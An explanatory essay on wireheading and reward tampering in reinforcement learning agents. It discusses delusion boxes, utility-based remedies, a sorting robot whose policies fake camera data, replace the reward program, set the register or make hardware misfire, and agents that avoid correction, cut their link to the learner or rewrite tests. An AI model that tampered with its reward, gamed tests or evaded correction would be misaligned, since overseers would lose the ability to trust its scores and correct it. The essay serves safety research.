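The knowledge-seeking agent does best when its observations rule out as many of the environments it initially considered as possible. It learns nothing further about the inner environment from signals it programmed itself, so it doesn't use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They describe their results as statements with arguments because not all of the arguments are rigorous proofs.

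Even the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is a function of its history, so a utility function over inputs doesn't by itself lead an agent to use the box. An agent uses the box if the box can produce the inputs that score highest.

"Delusion" is also a slightly misleading word for what the reward-seeking agent does, because the agent needn't believe anything false. It can alter the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still sees the world accurately while receiving a 1 at every step. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, have to overwrite observations they could have learned from. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that if the agent and the reward program share a camera, the agent's need for information gives it some reason to keep the lens clear, but that this reason disappears if each has its own camera.

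An agent that has secured a constant reward can still have a large effect on the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and analyse a special case in which the only possible replacement is a trivial program that makes the box output zeros. In this case, the best policy for getting reward also best preserves the original code. The agent will act on the inner environment whenever something there threatens that code, even though its utility function refers only to its inputs.

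### Evaluating the predicted world

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed what are now called observation-utility agents. Such an agent has a utility function over interaction histories and itself applies this function to each history it predicts, whereas a reward-seeking agent predicts which number the reward program will send it. An observation-utility agent treats smashing the machine that runs the reward program as another event in the predicted history, and a large number that arrives afterwards adds no utility unless the utility function values it.

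Dewey also allowed for uncertainty about the right utility function. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent in this version has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates on the interaction history. To evaluate a possible future, it scores the whole history with each candidate function and weights each score by how probable that function would be after that history.

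Faked inputs remain a problem because a function of observations alone gives the same value to a diamond and a perfect picture of one. Including the agent's actions helps in principle. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a designer could give reward only while the agent's history matches that policy. On one of their grids, this means rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, walks right and then stops. This function is much like Leike and colleagues' function that rewards only acceptable histories, and it is about as impractical, because anyone who could write it could program the policy directly.

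Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed applying the utility function to the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers from its history a program, *q*, that explains its observations. This program has internal states, *z*, which stand for things in the environment that the agent may not see directly. The utility of a history is then

*u*(*h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z*|*h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

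The agent estimates the probability, given the history, of each series of internal states the environment might have gone through. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that series and adds up the results. This is the same calculation as the drone's expected tree count, with probabilities that come from a learned model.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set the two ways of scoring a plan side by side for an agent that takes a single action *a*:

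Reward agent: *V*(*a*) = Σ_s Σ_r *B*(*s*|*a*) *B*(*r*|*s*) *r*

Utility agent: *V*(*a*) = Σ_s *B*(*s*|*a*) *u*(*s*)

*B* is the agent's belief, *s* is the resulting state, and *r* is the reward the agent then observes. The utility agent's formula doesn't contain *r*.

Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning if it plays properly and will otherwise lose. The reward agent and the utility agent both value proper play at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose the program could instead set its sensor to report a win, but would lose the game by doing so. The reward agent values this at 1, the number it would observe, while the utility agent values it at −1, because the board would show a loss. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people pleasant illusions that cut them off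 from the real world, and which only the reward agent would enter.

One of Hibbard's examples shows how an agent can learn that there is something behind its inputs. A hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent sees a reading of the switch but can overwrite the reading with any value. If it overwrites the reading for a step or two and then stops, the old value usually comes back. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the simplest model of the observations includes a switch.

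Hibbard gives the agent a utility of 1 whenever its previous guess matches the switch. By watching the reading, the agent can be certain of three in every four switch positions and has an even chance of guessing the fourth, so its utility averages 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the reading, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the reading alone. An agent whose utility depended on matching the reading could overwrite the reading with its own guess and score 1 every time.

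The argument relies on the agent needing information. Hibbard notes that if the environment were deterministic and the agent had already learned an accurate model of it, the agent would gain nothing from further observations, so it would have no reason to fake or protect its inputs. Hibbard also acknowledges arguing from two examples without proving that a broad class of agents behaves this way.

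Designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests including descriptions, such as "John Smith" and "healthy", that the agent can later match to parts of the model. If nothing matches, the agent may fail. Everitt and Hutter see this as the main drawback of utility agents, particularly when the model is a neural network whose internal states the designers can't read.

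They considered having the agent learn its utility function from rewards. It isn't enough for the agent to treat each reward as evidence of how good the current state is. An agent that does this and takes every reward at face value concludes that a state with a faked reward of 1 has a utility of 1. They prove that this agent values every action exactly as the ordinary reward agent does. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* raises the more general concern that, if a large reward is supposed to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute this.

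Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent has one set of beliefs about which rewards it will observe and another about how good various states are. It may take an action only if both give the same probabilities for the rewards that follow. If it sets its sensor to report 1, it is nearly certain of observing a 1, but its beliefs about how good states are don't make it nearly certain that its state will be worth 1. The rule therefore forbids this action without requiring the designers to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. However, the designers must give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever nobody has tampered with anything, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly.

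### Scoring the future with today's reward program

Tampering with the reward program needs a different remedy from tampering with its input. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the program if it breaks any of the conditions under which designers expect the program to match their intentions. The agent must usually leave the code alone and not interfere with the feedback that corrects it, so avoiding a correction counts as tampering, just as editing the code does. One of their examples builds on a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

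Their remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. It is easiest to follow on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the reward at time *t* is

*R*ₜ = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

The Θs are the signs on the two floor tiles. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the signs are as the designers want, with +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

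Take two agents with the same knowledge and the same planning ability. At time *k*, the future-program agent scores each later state with the reward program that will then be in place. The present-program agent uses the program in place at the moment it plans:

Future-program agent: Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

Present-program agent: Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ_k)

Both agents consider flipping the sign for rocks and then delivering everything. They make the same prediction: one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, both signs at +1, and a 3 in the reward register at every step from then on. The future-program agent applies the predicted signs and gets 1 + 2 = 3, while the present-program agent applies today's signs and gets 1 − 2 = −1. The present-program agent also predicts the 3 in the register, but doesn't use it in its calculation.

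These are the scores per step for four plans, once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Goal area | Future-program score | Present-program score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the signs, deliver the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the signs, deliver everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the rock sign, deliver everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Flip the rock sign, deliver the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

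The two plans that deliver everything leave the same objects in the same places. Flipping the sign raises the future-program agent's score from −1 to 3. It does not change the present-program agent's score, because an action can alter later versions of the program but not the version the agent used to choose that action.

Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to change its utility function, because it judges every proposed change by the function it already has. The theorem applies to the future-program agent too, but that agent's goal is to receive large numbers, and rewriting the reward program serves this goal without changing it. People sometimes argue that a capable agent would protect its reward program because agents generally try to preserve their goals, but that argument fails for this agent. This is a narrower point than Turner's claim that a reward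 function isn't a utility function at all.

The present-program agent has its own complication, because the program in place now may later change. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the grid, the signs start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on the direct route to the objects, and visiting the user's tile corrects both signs. The future-program agent ends up with both signs at +1 and delivers everything.

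The present-program agent's actions depend on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it foresees that a correction would make it start delivering diamonds, it rates that outcome as worse under its present program, so it walks around the user, leaves the sign tiles alone and delivers rocks. If it instead plans as though its present program will govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the signs. It sets off to fetch rocks, passes the user, receives the correction and delivers diamonds.

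Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one agent design for every purpose. An agent that foresees changes to its program will guard it against accidents, but may also guard it against its designers. An agent without this foresight accepts corrections but won't look for them. An agent that is uncertain about the intended reward, and trusts the user, would go to the user as soon as possible. It might also press for information in ways the user wouldn't like, such as forceful interrogation.

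These results depend on three assumptions about the reward program. It must affect the world only through the agent's actions. It must score states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the agent that foresees changes, it must also reveal nothing about how the world works. These assumptions can realistically fail. For example, if other agents could read the program, an agent might rewrite the program to convince them that it will cooperate.

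Fifteen years after the delusion box, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the principle into a working method for deep reinforcement learning. Their algorithm treats learning from each new experience as a change to the agent that it can accept or reject. When an observed reward differs enough from what a learned reward model predicts, the algorithm makes two temporary copies of the agent, trains one with the new experience and the other without it, and predicts how each would behave. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and future value. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the algorithm discards the experience.

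In Opryshko and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch makes the observed reward for a rock +10, although the designers still prefer diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The new method performed about as well as a learner that received the true reward, both in this grid and in the study's six other environments. The method needs some initial experience without hacking, because otherwise its estimates can't distinguish progress on the task from an exploit. For the grids, this experience came from versions without the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimates are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it.

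### Faked inputs, wrong models and learned policies

Using today's reward program doesn't help if the agent can feed that program false inputs. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward program counts the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. The program never changes, so the future-program and present-program agents give this plan the same high score.

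Everitt and colleagues suggest combining their remedy with Hibbard's, so that today's reward program evaluates the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera images. The program must then be able to interpret these beliefs. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) mean that a diamond is probably in the goal area. If further training reversed their order, the same program would encourage the opposite behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with a grid on which a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato plant. Their method succeeded there, but they had given it a model of the environment that the bucket didn't affect.

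An agent that evaluates its model of the world is only as reliable as that model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and gets shot while trying to dry their hair. The person's goal was harmless and nobody had tampered with anything. A correct model doesn't fix a badly chosen goal, so a present-program agent with the wrong signs and no user to correct them will still deliver rocks.

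All of these designs also assume that the agent predicts futures and scores them with the function its designers gave it. Everitt and colleagues analyse only whether that function is a good one, not whether a learned system would adopt it. A network trained by policy gradients need not evaluate any futures. Even if it is trained on whatever number the register holds, it might learn to deliver the diamond and leave the signs alone, for instance because it never stepped on a sign tile during training.

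## Policies that earn the same reward by different means

In 2022 Leo Gao listed some of the policies that a reinforcement learning algorithm could select when the program and hardware that compute its reward are part of the world. One policy changes the world as intended, so that the reward program returns a high number. Another replaces the reward program with one that returns higher numbers. A third sets the reward register to a high number, and a fourth makes a particular transistor in the processor misfire. Gao argued that each policy optimises something in the outside world, which one can write as a utility function.

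A policy that feeds the sensors false data, which Everitt and colleagues call input tampering, fits the same pattern. All five policies can earn the same reward. Whether they do depends largely on how the largest number the learning algorithm accepts compares with the reward available from the intended task.

### A sorting robot

A robot has 40 parcels to sort in each run. A camera records the parcels that land in the right bins, and a reward program on a nearby computer gives one point for each. The program writes the total to a register on a chip in the training computer, and the learning algorithm reads the register when the run ends. The register has eight bits, so it can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255.

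Assume that the robot has some way of interfering with every part of this chain. How it does so doesn't matter here. These are the utility functions over the world that the five policies appear to optimise:

| Policy | *U*(*w*), where *w* is the world history of one run |
|---|---|
| Sort the parcels | Parcels in the right bins at the end |
| Feed the camera false data | Correctly sorted parcels that appear in the camera's data |
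| Replace the reward program | The number that the reward program returns |
| Set the register | The number in that register at the end |
| Make the transistor misfire | 1 if that transistor misfires at the end, otherwise 0 |

The transistor lies between the register and the learning algorithm. When it misfires, the algorithm reads every bit as 1, which gives 255 whatever the register holds.

Suppose the four tampering policies leave the parcels on the belt and go for the largest number they can get. At the end of the run, the chain holds these values:

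| Policy | Parcels in the right bins | Parcels in the camera's data | Program's output | Register | Number the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the parcels | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Feed the camera false data | 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Replace the reward program | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Set the register | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 |
| Make the transistor misfire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 |

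Each tampering policy leaves zeros up to the link it interferes with and 255 from there on.

The list of utility functions pairs each policy with the first thing in the chain that it changes. This pairing is natural, but one run doesn't prove it. The register holds 255 in three of the rows, so a robot that wanted a high number there could feed the camera false data, replace the program or set the register directly. A robot that replaces the program might want a high output from the program, or a high number in the register or the learner. Its behaviour is evidence only against its aim being the parcels or the camera's data.

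The sorting policy is even harder to interpret, because every number in its row is 40. If the robot knows no way to tamper, sorting is its best means of raising any of them. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, groups the sensor data, the evaluation, the stored reward and the weight update as "reward on the episode", on the grounds that doing well on one nearly always goes with doing well on the others during training. This is true of the sorting row. For a robot that cannot tamper, sorted parcels and large numbers in the register go together as reliably as doors and the colour red in the training mazes that Hubinger and colleagues described. In each of the other rows, at least one link differs from the rest, and a robot that cared about one link would behave differently from a robot that cared about another.

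### A maximum that sorting can reach

If the learning algorithm treats any number above 40 as 40, the last column of the table becomes 40 in every row, and the five policies tie.

When each policy earns a reward of 40, the update has no basis for favouring one over another. In a batch with one run of each policy, the average is also 40, so subtracting it gives every run a score of 0 and the weights don't change. If the algorithm doesn't subtract the average, it multiplies every run's gradient by 40.

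More rewards of the same kind don't break the tie. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives and a fault may have altered. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, so 1 here stands for the robot's 40 points.

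In one possible world, sorting is truly worth 1 and setting the register is truly worth 0, but a fault makes setting the register look like it is worth 1 too. In a second world, the true values are swapped, and the fault affects sorting instead. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so a policy that earns the maximum true reward in one world earns none in the other.

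Everitt and colleagues show that if any true reward and any fault are possible, every possible world has a mirror of this kind. Every policy's worst-case loss, compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the truth, is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. Any designer can use knowledge from outside the reward data to see that the mirror world is absurd, because nobody builds a sorting robot to fill a register.

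Evidence from other situations can help distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation, so it has no evidence against a fault that inflates the reward there. Some agents in the same 2017 paper can also learn about a situation from other situations, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether it was good to stand in the shower. If at most *q* situations give false reports, a majority vote among more than 2*q* of them gives the right answer, so three are enough when at most one is faulty. But the sorting robot has only one score for each run, and that score comes through the chain it may have altered.

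Policies that earn the same reward don't always behave the same way. The five policies earn the same reward, but a visitor to the sorting hall can see whether the parcels are in the bins. If two robots both sort, one for the sake of the parcels and the other for the number in the register, they behave the same way too, and a visitor couldn't tell them apart by watching.

*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 essay on what drives trained systems, is mainly about the second kind of tie. It argues that the motivations training favours most all lead to the same behaviour during training but may lead to different behaviour afterwards. A footnote limits this claim to cases with only one best way to behave. The capped sorting robot isn't such a case, because it has at least five best ways to behave, four of which leave the parcels on the belt.

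The effect of a cap also depends on where it is. A cap of 40 in the reward program limits the sorting policy and the false-data policy. The other three policies still deliver 255, because one replaces the program, which removes the cap, and the other two act on the register and the transistor, which come after the program. A cap works only against interference that happens earlier in the chain. A policy that could edit a cap in the learning algorithm itself would add one more entry to Gao's list.

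### A maximum that sorting cannot reach

Without the learner's cap, the limit is the 255 that the register can hold. Sorting all 40 parcels yields 40, while each tampering policy yields 255.

The update now favours tampering over sorting. In a batch with one run of each policy, the average is (40 + 4 × 255)/5 = 212. The sorting run scores −172 and each tampering run +43, so the update makes sorting less likely and tampering more likely. A single tampering run can be enough to cause this. If four runs sort and one sets the register, the average is 83, so each sorting run scores −43 and the tampering run scores +172. The update then makes sorting less likely even though the robot sorted every parcel perfectly in those four runs. These examples don't show how likely a tampering run is to occur.

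Gao wrote that, for an embedded agent, the policies with the highest reward of all consist of tampering policies. The example shows when this is right. Let *h* be the highest expected return of any policy that leaves the reward process alone, and τ the highest of any policy that tampers with it:

- If τ > *h*, every optimal policy tampers.
- If τ = *h*, honest and tampering policies are joint optima.
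- If τ < *h*, every optimal policy is honest.

At a cap of 255, τ is 255 and *h* is 40. At a cap of 40, they are equal. The last case arises when the robot can't reach the reward process, or when its attempts to tamper often fail. So tampering policies are the only optimal ones when tampering can reach the maximum and the intended task cannot. When both can reach it, tampering policies tie with policies that do the task. Gao's statement covers the first of these situations and overstates the second.

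An optimal policy that tampers might still do the task. A robot that sets the register to 255 and then sorts all 40 parcels earns the same reward as one that sets it and stops. A maximum reward shows that the robot has tampered, because sorting alone can't produce it, but doesn't show whether the robot sorted the parcels.

Even a small difference in observed reward can lead an agent to a corrupt state. In one of Everitt and colleagues' 2017 examples, an honest state gives a reward of 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small, and a corrupt state displays a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the corrupt state. They also ran a simulation in which honest tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and a corrupt tile displayed 1. Q-learning, the method behind deep Q-networks, settled on the corrupt tile. An agent can also earn a high reward for the wrong behaviour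 without tampering with any machinery. They describe a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score, and lost every race.

Failure rates change the comparison. Suppose an attempt to set the register succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise earns nothing. At a maximum of 255, tampering has the higher expected reward when

255*p* > 40

which means whenever it succeeds more than about 16% of the time. With a sixteen-bit register, which can hold 65,535, one success in about 1,600 attempts would be enough. At a cap of 40, tampering earns 40*p* on average, so it loses to perfect sorting unless it never fails. If the robot misplaces two parcels in a typical run, tampering wins when *p* exceeds 38/40, or 95%. The exact tie between the five policies is therefore fragile, and small imperfections on either side decide it.

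*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of practical safety research, reached roughly this conclusion about capping rewards. A cap can prevent strategies that rarely succeed but earn enormous rewards when they do. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, a cap can't prevent it from closing its eyes, since that always works and earns no more than cleaning up would. If the parcel program started each run at 40 points and lost one for every unsorted parcel in view, covering the camera would earn all 40 points without any false pictures.

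The survey adds that designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. A cap of one point per reading wouldn't limit the parcel robot to 40, because it could generate any number of false readings.

Designers also have to know where to set the cap. If they set it at 30, the robot gains nothing by sorting the last ten parcels. If they set it at 50, honest work can't reach it. When the number of parcels varies from day to day, any fixed cap will be wrong on most days. Scoring the fraction of parcels sorted, from 0 to 1, avoids this problem. A coding task that gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise also caps the reward at 1, which is why solving the problem and rewriting the tests can earn the same reward. But if one of the tests is wrong and no honest program can pass it, only gaming or tampering earns the 1.

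Another approach is quantilisation, studied by Everitt and colleagues, in which the agent tries every option, sets a reward threshold and picks at random among the options that score above it. With a threshold of 40, the agent can still choose the sorting policy even when tampering yields 255, because the rule ignores how far an option exceeds the threshold. If the robot chose evenly among the five policies, it would sort one time in five. The method does much better when legitimate ways of scoring well greatly outnumber corrupt ones. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and on some generous assumptions about how common high rewards are and how freely the agent can move, the average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a loss close to 1.

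### Changing the machinery

Reward can't separate the five policies when they tie, but changes to the machinery can. Suppose training has ended and the weights are fixed. Each policy really does pursue the utility function listed for it, can find out about changes, and has the means to respond. Engineers then make one of four changes:

- The program starts writing to a new register, and the learner reads that one instead. The old register still works.
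- The reward program moves to another computer.
- An equivalent chip replaces the chip that carries the register and the transistor. It has the same inputs, outputs and memory addresses, but different wiring inside.
- Nothing physical changes, but the engineers tell the robot that nobody uses its score any more.

The numbers in the table are what the learner would receive, with a maximum of 255.

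| Policy | New register | Program on another computer | Equivalent chip | "Your score is no longer used" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the parcels | Sorts: 40 | Sorts: 40 | Sorts: 40 | Sorts |
| Feed the camera false data | Carries on: 255 | Carries on: 255 | Carries on: 255 | Carries on |
| Replace the reward program | Carries on: 255 | Replaces it on the new computer: 255 | Carries on: 255 | Carries on |
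| Set the register | Sets the old register: 0 | Carries on: 255 | Sets the register at the same address: 255 | Carries on |
| Make the transistor misfire | Makes the old transistor misfire: 0 | Carries on: 255 | Has nothing to act on: 0 | Carries on |

The new register reveals the two policies that depend on the last links of the chain, because each keeps producing the fact it values while the learner receives 0. The equivalent chip then distinguishes these two policies, because it has a register at the old address but no counterpart to the old transistor.

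None of the four changes affects the sorting policy or the false-data policy, because they all happen downstream of the camera. Replacing the camera with scales under the bins would separate these two policies. The sorting robot would still earn 40, while the other robot would keep falsifying camera data that no longer reached the program.

Each row depends on exactly how one describes the goal. "That register" here means the register at a certain address. A robot that valued whichever register the learner reads would move to the new one after the first change and go on earning 255. A robot that valued certain physical memory cells would lose interest in the training computer once an engineer removed the old chip. "The reward program" could mean whatever program scores the run or whatever program runs on the old computer. All these versions behave identically until somebody changes something.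 Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that one can always add another condition to a goal therefore applies to goals about hardware as much as to goals about cheese, and testing each extra condition requires a separate change.

A real policy might also have learned a fixed routine rather than a goal. If a robot that used to replace the reward program keeps editing files on the old computer after the program has moved, it may value the output of that particular machine, or it may not know about the move. The table assumes that the robot knows. An engineer would have to rule out ignorance of the move, for instance by checking whether the robot goes to the new computer after learning where the program is.

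The transistor policy is hypothetical, but selection has produced real solutions that depended on a single piece of hardware. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and circuits, describes an experiment by Adrian Thompson. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the designs that score best, rewired a reconfigurable chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The resulting circuits worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities that another chip of the same model would not have shared. The selection process did not penalise this dependence, because every test took place on the same chip.

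*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They got a radio receiver instead, which used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Some of those signals were stable for the two milliseconds that the experimenters sampled, which was long enough to earn a good score.

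Both experiments show that selection can produce a circuit that relies on a physical fact missing from the designers' description of the task, and that the circuit needn't represent that fact. Thompson's circuits did the intended task, while Bird and Layzell's exploited the way performance was measured. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning or reward tampering. In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot could learn to stand there without having any concept of a circuit.

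The last column of the table is the same in every row because none of the five utility functions depends on how the score is used. A robot that values the number in the register values it even if the number has no consequences. If telling the robot that its score is unused changes its behaviour, it probably valued something else, such as the effect of the score on its own training.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes policies that seek the reward used in the weight update. Such a policy would overwrite the number that enters the update if it could, even if the tests failed and the log recorded a low reward. The parcel robot's transistor policy has this result, since the register holds 0 but the learner receives 255. An engineer might notice the unsorted parcels, but would find nothing suspicious in the register.

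Redwood Research considers it ambiguous what such a policy would do once there is no update. The policy might act as though it were still in training, on the chance that it is. It might also disbelieve the engineers, so telling a robot about a change is weaker evidence than making the change where the robot can check it.

### A register that nothing reads

Gao also lists a policy whose objective concerns a particular register in a particular place, even if that register has no connection to the learning algorithm. According to Gao, such a policy can exist but the algorithm doesn't select it. A reader asked why not, arguing that selection happens only during training, so a policy that sets the register and then disconnects the learning algorithm is as likely to be selected as one that sets the register and leaves the algorithm connected.

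Two utility functions make the disagreement easier to see. Let *r*ₜ be the number in the register at the end of run *t*, and let *c*ₜ be 1 if the learner reads the register then and 0 if it doesn't:

Values the register regardless: *U*(*w*) = Σₜ *r*ₜ

Values the register only while the learner reads it: *U*(*w*) = Σₜ *c*ₜ*r*ₜ

As long as the learner reads the register after every run, *c*ₜ is always 1 and the two sums are equal. If the robot has no opportunity to affect the connection and no reason to expect it to change, the same actions are best under both functions. Both policies then earn 255, or 40 under the cap, and the algorithm makes the same updates to both. While the connection holds, training can't distinguish the policies, and neither can watching the robot, because it behaves the same way under both.

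The two robots would behave differently if an engineer were about to unplug the register from the learner. The robot that values the register only while it is connected has a reason to prevent this. The other robot has no such reason, and will keep setting the register to 255 after it is unplugged.

Gao's statement is true of a register that was never connected. For example, the sorting hall might have a spare register that nothing else reads or writes to. A robot that spends its runs setting this register to 255 leaves the parcels on the belt, so the learner receives a reward of 0. Those runs score below average when compared with sorting runs that earn 40, so the update makes them less likely. The reader's reply is true of a register that was connected throughout training and came loose afterwards. The two claims are compatible because they describe different situations, both of which Gao's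 phrase "not connected" covers.

The reader mentioned one exception, the policy that actively cuts the connection. After the cut there are no more updates, so the policy can't be corrected or reinforced any further. Suppose the robot sets the register in half its runs. If it leaves the connection alone and its other runs earn less, later updates will make it set the register more often. If it cuts the connection, it will keep setting the register in half its runs.

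A third possibility is a register that the learner doesn't read but that gets its number from the same source as the one it does read. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training reinforces, gives a modern example of a coding agent that wants a high reward number in the log files. The log only records the reward, and the learning algorithm uses another copy. Changing the log alone doesn't make training any more likely to reinforce the agent's motivation. But if the agent's best option is to pass the tests, passing them raises both copies, and training reinforces the motivation even though the log has no influence on training.

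Suppose the program that scores the parcel robot writes each score to both the register and a log in the office, and the robot values only the number in the log. As long as the robot can't reach the log directly, it sorts parcels, both records show 40, and it gets the same update as a robot that cares about parcels. If it later gains access to the log, it can write 255 there and leave the parcels alone. The register then shows 0, and training begins to remove the behaviour. If training ends before the robot gains access, no update ever penalises the goal.

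## Can a policy want reward itself?

Gao's list includes policies that pursue a number in a register or the misfiring of a transistor, but no policy that simply wants reward. Gao argued that there couldn't be one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An embedded agent has no single, well-defined reward channel. Several events in and around its reward process could each count as "the reward".
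2. Each of these events is a fact about the world.
3. A policy that wants reward must want one of these facts.
4. So no policy has reward as such for its objective. It has a utility function over the world, just like a policy that wants parcels in bins.

The second premise applies the earlier point that any preference about an agent's inputs can be restated exactly as a preference about world histories. The first and third premises are easier to doubt.

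### Five things that "reward" could mean

Suppose a supervisor watches the parcel robot. The reward for a run could be the supervisor's approval, the number the reward program returns, the number in the register, the number that scales the weight update, or the fact that training keeps this policy as the next one. These usually change together, but they don't in four unusual runs. The learner subtracts the batch average, which is 20 in every row except the third, where it is 40.

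| Run | Approval | Program's output | Register | Number in the update | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every parcel but breaks the contents | Low | 40 | 40 | +20 | Yes |
| Sorts 8 parcels, and a fault changes one stored bit | Low | 8 | 136 | +116 | Yes |
| Sorts every parcel, as does every other run in the batch | High | 40 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Sorts every parcel, and then the company deletes the weights | High | 40 | 40 | +20 | No |

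Each pair of candidates differs in at least one row. In the second row, the fault turns 8 (00001000 in binary) into 136 (10001000). The third row needs no fault. A robot that wanted a large number in the update would benefit if the other runs in its batch went badly, but a robot that wanted a large number in the register would have no reason to care about those runs.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking, contains a working example of the first kind of gap. An agent on a small grid gets a reward of +1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their measure, which the agent never sees, gives +1 for the first box and −1 for each additional one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in every box. With two boxes, this plan gets a reward of 2 but scores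 0 on the designers' measure. Pushing in only one box scores 1 on both.

The oddest candidate is being picked as the next policy. Gao observed that every policy on the list could use its strategy to achieve this, but that wanting to be picked is also a preference about the world, and one that doesn't involve reward. Taken literally, this preference can conflict with a high score. A policy that wanted its successor to be exactly like itself would prefer the third run, where the weights don't change, to a run with a large positive score that changes them.

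### Testing the premises

The claim that wanting reward means wanting something in the world doesn't depend on the first premise. Anyone who can read the training code can declare one of its variables to be the reward, which gives the setup a single reward channel, contrary to that premise. But a policy that wanted a large number in that variable would still want something to be true of a computer. The first premise supports a different claim, that none of the candidates for "the reward" fits the name better than the others.

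The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* discusses a suggestion by Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook, that the agents of reinforcement learning are like little people inside our minds. In the theory, the agent receives reward as an input, but an animal has to infer from what it perceives how rewarding something is and generate the signal itself. The animal therefore has a reward channel if "the agent" means the part of its brain that receives the signal, but not if it means the whole animal.

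The second premise holds only if "fact about the world" covers more than physical events such as a number appearing in a machine. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* distinguishes policies that care about the output of a concrete reward process from those that care about a "platonic" one. For example, a policy trained in 2023 might care, in 2024, about how the 2023 reward process would score its actions. Nobody runs that process any more, so there is no output to falsify. One can still rank world histories for this policy by applying the old reward program, as a mathematical function, to what happens in each. The premise therefore still holds in its broader sense, but this policy comes close to what people might mean by wanting reward itself, and it isn't on Gao's list. It resembles the present-program agent, which scores every future with today's program.

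The third premise assumes that a policy must want one exact thing, but people's desires are rarely so exact. Someone who wants money may never have decided whether that means banknotes, a bank balance or the things that money buys. High inflation would force them to decide, but the desire can guide a whole career without their ever doing so. A language model that has learned the word "reward" from text could likewise want "high reward" without having settled exactly what that means.

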